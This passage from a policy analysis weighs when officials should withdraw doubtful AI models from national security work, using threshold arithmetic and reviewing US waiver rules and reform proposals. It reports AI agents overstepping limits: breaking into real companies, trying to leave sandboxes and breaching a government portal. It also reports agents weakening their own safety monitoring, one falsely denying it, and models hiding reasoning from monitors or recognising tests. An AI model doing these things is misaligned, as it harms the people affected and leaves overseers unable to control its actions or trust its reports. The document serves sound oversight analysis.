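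In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had often referred to the internet as a simulation. But by September it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way. An official who kept Mythos 5 in August could have cited Anthropic's July interpretation in her defense, but she could no longer do so by October.

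The evidence was also slow to surface. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It did not discover the fourth, from January, until August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as bad. Its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had complete records and still took seven months to notice a break-in, so an agency with partial records may never notice a misfiled report.

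Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents to see whether newer models would behave better. The sandbox in the table is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
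| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These figures bear on a claim about higher-stakes settings that Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The claim has some support. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its scoring, and in 38% of runs it attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of eight ordinary Claude models did so. But the table also shows how poorly one kind of misbehavior can predict another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises.

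Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released models. This should reassure the hypothetical intelligence unit, whose model only sorts reports, much more than an agency that conducts offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's terms for military users allowed.

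*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the latest four "critical", but it had taken months to discover or disclose them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News) reports that on 20 October the company described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

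To an official, weakened monitoring differs from other faults because it makes harm both more likely and harder to trace to anyone. An inquiry would rely on the monitoring records to find out what a model had done.

### Incidents elsewhere and near misses inside

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter controls on AI.

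This reaction shows that a breach can cause political anger even when it does little damage. But the agent was OpenAI's and the Australian government was its victim, so no minister had to explain why a department had kept using it. An American or British official could learn from the case that agents sometimes enter government systems without permission, but would learn little from it about a model that reads intelligence reports on a closed network.

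In August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessed their design, and could now resume most of its testing.

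The agents reached real people, so this was more than a near miss, but it is a useful example of a public body responding to its own bad experience. AISI interrupted work central to its mission and published the reason. Its officials had an easier choice than those in the invented unit, because nobody dies if a test starts two months late, and an institute that exists to find dangerous behavior gains credibility by reporting it. They also suspended an activity rather than giving up the model permanently.

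Harm to a mission would get an official's attention soonest, but an agency would normally classify the details, and the harm may be ambiguous evidence about the model. Suppose that in a given year a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing deaths by burying a warning, while a safe but imperfect one has a 5% chance. If such deaths occur, the likelihood ratio of 4 raises a 1% probability that the model is dangerous to only about 4%. A decent laboratory test can provide stronger evidence, but its result probably wouldn't end the official's career, as the deaths might.

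### Why a clean result may mean less than it used to

Testers and overseers judge a model partly by what it does and partly by the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains why both kinds of evidence may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

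One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models can also leave content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over very long texts. In simulated escapes from weak sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

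Models may also recognize tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release examination, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though this doesn't prove that it changed its behavior.

AISI sees some use in monitoring, which works best where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning without being asked to.

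The effect on an official's decision can be large. Take the earlier test, which 80% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones fail, and suppose the official initially puts the chance of danger at 5%. A pass lowers it to about 1.1%, under the public's threshold of 2.5%. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that would have failed recognize the test and behave well. A pass then leaves the chance of danger at 3.1%, which is too high to justify keeping the model, but the official would see the same test report in both cases.

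### From a failed test to a decision

Failed tests can also be hard to interpret. Suppose 50% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones fail a certain test, so a dangerous model is 10 times as likely to fail. If an official starts from a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, a failure raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9.2%.

The 9.2% chance is well above the public's threshold of 2.5% and far below the pure blame-avoider's 50%. Allowing the agency to restrict the model instead of withdrawing it does not remove this disagreement. On the earlier numbers, restriction is best for the public only up to 8%, so at 9.2% the agency should withdraw the model. The pure blame-avoider would not even restrict it until the chance reached about 13%, so she can file the result and change nothing.

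An official's conclusion depends on the initial estimate of danger as well as the test result. If the official initially puts the chance of danger at 0.1%, the same failure raises it to only 1%, and keeping the model is right. If the initial estimate is 10%, the failure raises it to 53%, and even the blame-avoider withdraws the model. Two officials can therefore read the same test report honestly and disagree, even if neither fears blame.

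### Several tests with the same flaw

A second failed test could persuade a reluctant official if it were independent of the first. The two likelihood ratios would multiply to 100, and the chance of danger would reach 50.3%, just enough to move her. But tests of the same model are seldom independent. Suppose both use scenarios that look artificial, and some safe models fail because they treat the exercise as a game. A safe model that has failed one test might then have an 80% chance of failing the other, and a dangerous one a 90% chance. The second failure would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and would raise the chance of danger from 9.2% to 10.2%.

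Anthropic's simulations may have a flaw of this kind. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Running the simulation 150 times makes the percentages more precise but does not show how the model would treat a situation it took to be real. The original incidents also overlap. Four of the seven runs repeated one exercise and hit the same company, and a single outside partner built the exercises for all seven.

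News coverage can similarly make one disclosure look like several. In September, an official could have read about OpenAI's misbehaving agents in Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. All three described the same six cases from one disclosure.

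The mistake is more dangerous when the model passes. If it passes five independent tests like those described above, a 1% chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.04%. But if dangerous models that recognize one test recognize them all, five passes are no more evidence than one, and the chance is still about 0.5%. An agency that wants better evidence should change the method. The official would probably learn more from checking a sample of the model's live work than from running the old test a sixth time.

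### Whether the risk is too speculative to count

A skeptic could accept all the arithmetic but dispute its inputs. Nobody has counted how many models are dangerous, whereas commanders can describe fairly precisely what they would lose without a tool. If officials withdrew every tool that someone could imagine going wrong, they would have none left. On this view, the official who files the failed test result and keeps using the model is giving appropriate weight to a speculative risk.

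Some commentators read the 2026 incidents this way. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face more a containment story than an attacker story and later, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the news was a real worry or marketing, and the firm's analyst Chirag Mehta mocked it as a boast about outdoing OpenAI.

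The marketing explanation is weak. A company might want to advertise a model that can break into systems, but it gains little by admitting that its own checks missed the problem. AISI, which has no model to sell, also reported misconduct by Mythos 5. McKerchar has a better case, since Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. That is a reason to restrict a model rather than withdraw it where an agency can isolate it reliably. But agencies also misconfigure networks, and some of their work requires an internet connection.

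The word "speculative" also runs together low probability, poor measurement and weak traceability, which should affect a decision in different ways.

A low probability is a reason to worry less about a harm. Drug regulators, for example, could weigh Tysabri's known risk of brain infection against its benefits. The threshold formula already discounts a rare harm by multiplying its severity by its probability. An official who discounts the harm again because it is speculative counts its low probability twice.

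Because measurement is poor, nobody knows the probability that a model is dangerous. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood", so the true risk could be higher or lower than an official assumes. Suppose she thinks the chance of danger is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, twice the public's threshold, so her ignorance doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible. A skeptic could reasonably object that equal weights are arbitrary. If she gives the lower figure a weight of 90%, the average falls to about 1.1%, which is below the threshold, and she should keep the model. The official and the skeptic should be arguing about these probabilities, and a better test might settle the disagreement.

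A model is no less dangerous because its harm is hard to trace. If the model buries a warning and nobody finds out why the attack succeeded, the same people die, but the official is less likely to be blamed. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents may change. If investigations become harder, harm will look more speculative to officials even if it doesn't become rarer.

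### Whether the 2026 incidents have shifted the blame

Before this year, an official who kept a questionable model in use could say that misalignment was a theory about future machines. That defense is now much weaker because named models have entered real systems, their developers have published accounts with dates, and at least one government body has suspended work after an incident of its own. An inquiry could reasonably ask the official whether she had read the reports.

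But traceability alone may not change her decision. Even if both kinds of harm were equally traceable, the pure blame-avoider's threshold would be 25%, and the failed test above raises her estimate only to 9.2%. The incidents would also have to increase the penalty she expects for keeping a model. If that penalty were ten times the penalty for withdrawal, with traceability at 40%, her threshold would be 5% and the failed test would be enough for her to withdraw the model.

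An official with mixed motives could change her decision if harm became easier to trace to her. Suppose she minds a punishment five times as much as a failed mission. If an inquiry had a 10% chance of tracing harm to her decision to keep the model, her threshold would be about 12%, and she would keep the model after the failed test. If publicity about the incidents raised that chance to 80%, her threshold would fall to about 9%, and she would withdraw it.

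So far, the incidents have probably shifted blame less than that. In all of those described here, the agents were working for developers or testers, so no official had to defend keeping one in operational use. The known damage was also small. In Baghdad, the fake bomb detector was banned only after an exceptionally deadly attack. Officials also have a respectable reason to wait, because the newer Claude models misbehaved less in Anthropic's simulations and an agency can hope that the next version will be better still.

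The shift should be greatest for agents that have internet access or carry out cyber operations, because an inquiry could point to a published case that closely resembles the agency's use. The official in the invented unit could still answer that none of the agents in the published cases was sorting intelligence reports. Her weak point is her own testers' finding that the model's stated reasons do not match its log, which an inquiry could compare with Anthropic's account of biased reasoning.

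## Rules and proposals that change who answers for the decision

Publicity about misbehaving AI agents has probably made it only a little easier to blame an official who keeps a doubtful model. A written rule could do more by requiring the official to sign for that decision and show that the model should stay in use. The US government has written two detailed sets of such rules for its own use of AI but has since rescinded the one that covered security agencies.

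### Two sets of rules

In October 2024, the Biden White House issued its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which covered AI in national security systems. In April 2025, Russell Vought, the Trump administration's budget director, set rules for civilian agencies in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

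Both documents require minimum practices, such as testing, risk assessment and human oversight, for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. Both also let an agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official in charge of its AI policy, grant waivers, which give written permission to keep using a system that does not meet a rule.

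| | 2024 framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to stop | Agencies "should not use" AI if its benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its unmitigated risks, or if realistic tests have not confirmed that it works as intended | Agencies "must safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices, and must cease it if they cannot properly reduce the risk |
| Grounds for a waiver | The practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security | The practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
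| Who signs | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate |
| How long it lasts | Up to a year, renewable | No fixed limit, but the Chief AI Officer must certify every year that it is still valid |
| Who is told | Agency leaders immediately, and the department head and national security adviser within three days | The White House budget office within 30 days |
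| What the public learns | Yearly totals of waivers | A summary of each waiver and its justification, where law and policy permit |

M-25-21 uses the firmer verb, but it would do less to stop an agency from using an unverified model. An agency can run the required test, get an ambiguous result, record it and still comply. Under the 2024 framework, the test had to confirm that the system would perform as intended and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. In the invented intelligence unit, the testers cannot explain why the model filed important reports as duplicates, so they have confirmed neither. If the framework's practices had applied, the official should have stopped using the model even without proof that it was dangerous.

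The framework also required the agency to compare AI with other ways of doing the work and show that AI was better suited to the task. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the tool. But the practices were binding only for high-impact uses, and the agency decided which uses those were. The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it was the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis. That presumption does not cover a model that sorts reports for analysts, though the general definition of high-impact might have covered the unit's model, since a buried warning could endanger national security.

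Both sets of rules apply to the AI function itself, not to the whole computer system around it. This helps with a problem in the Pentagon's authorization process, where a model inside a larger system may have no separate authorization to revoke. M-25-21 also requires the person who accepts the risk to sign an impact assessment. That person must receive comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system, so it would be hard for them to claim later that they didn't know about any doubts the reviewer raised.

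### What is in force in December 2026

President Trump replaced the 2024 national security memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He also rescinded the earlier memorandum's "associated guidance," which almost certainly includes the framework. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the budget director had until 3 September to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. Trump wanted the policy to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. No such policy is publicly known. A classified annex was due the same day, so there may be rules that outsiders cannot see.

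M-25-21 is still in force, but it excludes national security systems, and its rules for high-impact AI do not bind intelligence agencies. No public AI rule therefore seems to require the official in the invented unit to stop using a doubtful model, though she can still revoke its authorization. Her agency may have kept internal policies based on the 2024 framework, since Trump told agencies to update their policies after the new guidance came out.

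NSPM-11 sets a general requirement that security agencies ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives "lip service" to constitutional rights.

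The memorandum's strictest signature rule concerns suppliers. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency may make exceptions of up to a year, including for mission-critical uses, but its head must personally report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. No public rule requires a similar report when an agency keeps a doubtful model from a supplier in good standing.

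Congress may add requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to have a way for people to intervene or shut them down, and a fail-safe for manual control. The military would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would make it harder for an official to say that nobody had warned her. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the spending bill, still cited the defense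 bill as a Senate bill.

The European Union's AI Act has the same gap, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. For the high-risk systems it covers, the Act sets a low standard of evidence for suspension. An organization with reason to think that such a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

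### How a waiver exposes or protects the person who signs

A waiver names someone who knew that a system fell short of a rule and accepted the risk anyway. After a disaster, an inquiry can start with that person. But the signer can reply that the rules allowed waivers, that she followed the procedure and that her superiors did not object.

Under the threshold formula, these effects can cancel out. In the earlier example, an official who cares only about blame withdraws the model once the chance that it is dangerous reaches 50%. If a waiver in her name doubles the chance that an inquiry traces harm to her, from 40% to 80%, her threshold falls to 25%. If following the procedure also halves her punishment, the threshold returns to 50%. If the procedure instead cuts her punishment by three quarters, the threshold rises to 100%, and the waiver has made her more willing to keep a dangerous model.

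The three-day notice in the 2024 framework showed the signer's reasoning to people who could overrule her. But if the national security adviser read the notice and did nothing, the signer could later share the blame with the White House.

Under both sets of rules, the person who signs waivers must also promote AI. The 2024 framework made Chief AI Officers responsible for removing barriers to responsible use, and Vought wanted them to "champion their agency's AI goals." They are unlikely to be the most skeptical judges of a waiver request. The arrangement also gives the official who runs the system someone else to blame.

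Mission need is a ground for a waiver, so the more an agency depends on a tool, the more easily it can justify an exemption. This is partly justified, because the public also loses more when an agency gives up a tool it badly needs. But whether the agency could have reduced its dependence is not part of the waiver test.

Civilian agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet M-25-21's minimum practices or stop any AI use that didn't comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them did. The Department of Labor paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, and filled in the compliance records for 90 others. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories.

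Agencies hardly used waivers. The Department of Energy had one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which excused a document-search tool from independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Some agencies instead exempted tools from the practices by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well have been correct, but reclassification requires less of senior officials than a waiver, which needs the Chief AI Officer's own determination and a report to the budget office. The National Archives limited waivers to "exceptional circumstances," according to the National Law Review. Making waivers harder to get in this way could lead to more reclassification.

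### What each proposal would change

Five proposals would each change the official's position differently. The table illustrates their effects on the official who cares only about blame and starts with a threshold of 50%.

| Proposal | Illustrative change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping conditions agreed before deployment | Chance of being blamed for a failure after withdrawal falls from 80% to 20% | 12.5% |
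| Authorizations that expire | Chance of being blamed for harm from a kept model rises from 40% to 80% | 25% |
| Outside body with power to suspend | Someone else can make the decision | Depends on the body |
| Protection for withdrawal in good faith | Penalty after withdrawal falls by half | 25% |
| Rehearsed operation without the model | Added chance of mission failure falls from 5% to 2% | 20% |

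The size of each change is a guess. The proposals also differ in how easily an official could get around them.

### Stopping conditions agreed before deployment

Before adopting a model, an agency can decide what result would make it stop using the model. Suppose the invented unit checks each month how the model handled 100 important reports. A sound model misfiles 1% of them and a dangerous one 5%, and the unit agrees to suspend the model if it misfiles four or more. A dangerous model would reach that threshold in about 74% of months and a sound one in about 1.8%. Reaching it is about 40 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so one such month would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 1% to 29%. A dangerous model would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding suspension for three months.

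Even a sound model would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the agency should prepare for short suspensions.

When an official suspends the model under the agreement, the decision looks expected, because the commander who wants the model agreed to the condition before anyone depended on the model. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) offers some experimental support for this idea. It compared ways of discouraging people from putting more money into a failing product in a business exercise. One method that worked was to set a minimum target in advance and change policy if the product missed it.

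An agency can get around such a condition without breaking it. If the unit reduces its monthly sample from 100 reports to 20 and still waits for four errors, the chance of catching a dangerous model falls from 74% to less than 2%. Somebody other than the model's users should therefore control the sample, and the condition should use an error rate instead of a count. An agency can also waive the condition when it becomes inconvenient, as civilian agencies can under M-25-21.

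A fixed condition also covers only faults that someone foresaw. The mismatch between the model's stated reasons and its log might be the most worrying result of the unit's test, but it would not count as a misfiled report, so the official would still need the power to suspend the model on her own judgment.

### Authorizations that expire

If an authorization ends on a set date, an official must sign a new one to keep the model. This could reverse the effect of omission bias. In the earlier example with equal traceability, the official's threshold was 44% when withdrawal was judged 1.8 times as harshly as keeping the model. If people came to see renewal as the act and expiry as the omission, the same ratio would give a threshold of 14%.

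A one-year limit would also cover officials who change posts often. Anyone who stayed in the post for more than a year would have to sign at least once and couldn't leave the decision to a successor.

Regular renewals did little to expose the weakness of the NSA's phone data program, because nobody asked the court that granted them to decide whether the program worked. An official who has to renew dozens of authorizations a year will probably sign most of them without much thought. Renewal would be a better check if she had to attach recent test results, any objections from people who disagreed, and an account of what the unit would do without the model.

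An authorization can also expire in the middle of an operation, and the unit may then lose a sound model because of a paperwork delay. An agency could allow short emergency extensions, but these can become routine too.

### An outside body with the power to suspend

An outside body can act without losing a tool it needs for its own work, as Commerce and the Food and Drug Administration have done. The outside reviewers of the NSA's phone program and of airport behavior detection lacked the power to act.

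NSPM-11 requires security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a model their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense in a war, when a supplier could otherwise stop an operation, but it weakens one outside check. A developer that discovers a deployed model is dangerous can only warn the agency, and an official still has to decide whether to withdraw it.

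The government has a few candidates for the role. One is the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which the Senate draft would require to ensure that the systems it covers work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Another candidate is the director of the NSA, whom Trump designated national manager for national security systems in June, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). The NSA has the clearances and technical knowledge, but it also uses these models and would be judging its own tools along with everyone else's.

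Critics of outside bodies worry that they would lack clearance or would not understand the mission. Clearance can be arranged, as it was when the civil liberties board examined secret terrorism cases in its review of the phone program, but understanding the mission is harder. An outside body might also suspend a model too quickly, because commanders would bear the loss. For example, suppose no replacement is running, withdrawal adds 50 percentage points to the chance of mission failure, and the public threshold is 25%. A body with a 2% chance of being blamed for a failed mission and an 80% chance of being blamed for harm from a model it left in use would suspend the model at about 6%.

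One compromise would let the outside body suspend a model for, say, 30 days, and let the agency head overrule the suspension in writing. The commander could then keep a vital tool during an emergency, but the agency head would have to take responsibility for that decision.

### Protection for officials who withdraw in good faith

Protecting officials who withdraw a model would lower the penalty they face if the withdrawal turns out badly. The 2024 framework offered a similar protection by requiring agencies to ensure that staff could report concerns about AI that harmed safety, privacy or civil liberties. That would have helped the testers who wrote the warning, but it did not protect an official who acted on the warning and then lost a mission.

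An agency could promise to judge an official who withdraws a model by how she decided. If she had read the test results, asked users what they would lose, considered restricting the model and recorded her reasons, a later mission failure would not count against her. To be fair, the agency would have to apply the same standard to an official who kept the model. This equal protection would not change the decision of an official who cares only about avoiding blame, because both penalties would shrink together. But it would bring the threshold of an official with mixed motives closer to the public's, which is 2.5%. In the earlier example, the official weighed a punishment ten times as heavily as a failed mission, and her threshold was 16%. If penalties for either choice fell by 80%, it would drop to about 6%.

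Psychologists have studied whether people decide better when others judge their reasoning instead of their results. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. This holds when the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach a decision, and when its views are unknown. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

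These conditions are hard to meet at the Pentagon, where officials already know from Hegseth's January memo which answer their leaders prefer. A reviewer from outside the chain of command would come closer to the audience that Lerner and Tetlock described. The official should also know the standard before she authorizes the model, because afterward she will have a decision to defend.

Simonson and Staw also found that people put less money into the failing product when they expected others to evaluate how they had decided rather than how the product fared. But in a later study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning,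 although the latter shared knowledge more effectively. Forecasters learn the results of many predictions, however, while an official may withdraw one model in her career and never find out whether it was dangerous, so judging her by a single result would teach her very little.

Protecting officials who withdraw a model could also excuse a careless or dishonest withdrawal. A judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism and that the official justification came after the decision. A broad promise of immunity might have shielded the people responsible. Requiring a record made before the decision would exclude that case, though officials can learn to write a convincing justification for a choice they have already made. An agency can also promise not to discipline an official, but it cannot stop legislators, reporters or the commanders she works with from blaming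 her.

### Rehearsed operation without the model

Rehearsal can change how much the agency loses without the model, while the other proposals change what happens to the official. If the invented unit worked without its model one day a month, it would find out how many warnings the analysts miss, and the analysts would keep some practice at finding them. Suppose people assume losing the model adds 50 percentage points to the chance of mission failure, and rehearsals show the true figure is 5. The public threshold would fall from 25% to 2.5%. An official who cares only about blame would now have a threshold of 50%, where before no evidence could have persuaded her to withdraw the model.

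If the 5-point risk is spread evenly over the year, 12 days of rehearsals without the model would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of failure. The unit could remove nearly all of that added risk by rehearsing on copies of old reports while the model kept working on live ones.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the closest thing to a large trial of withdrawing a model. Because the military replaced Claude with other models, the removal showed that Claude was replaceable but not whether analysts could manage without AI. NSPM-11 should make replacement easier still, since it requires agencies to speed up the adoption of models from several suppliers. A second supplier would help less if both suppliers' models had the same fault.

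Rehearsals can make a unit look less dependent on the model than it is, because managers may schedule them for quiet days, bring in extra staff or warn everyone a week ahead. A realistic rehearsal may show that the model is indispensable, in which case the official should demand stronger evidence before withdrawing it. This would still be useful to know, because the agency could then fund a substitute before it needed one.

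Few officials will order rehearsals without AI if they gain nothing from the results. Under Hegseth's January memo, military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, so a commander who ran a whole exercise without it could lose funding. A commander could avoid this by switching the model off for only part of an exercise, and the department could remove the risk by counting that part as a test of its AI.
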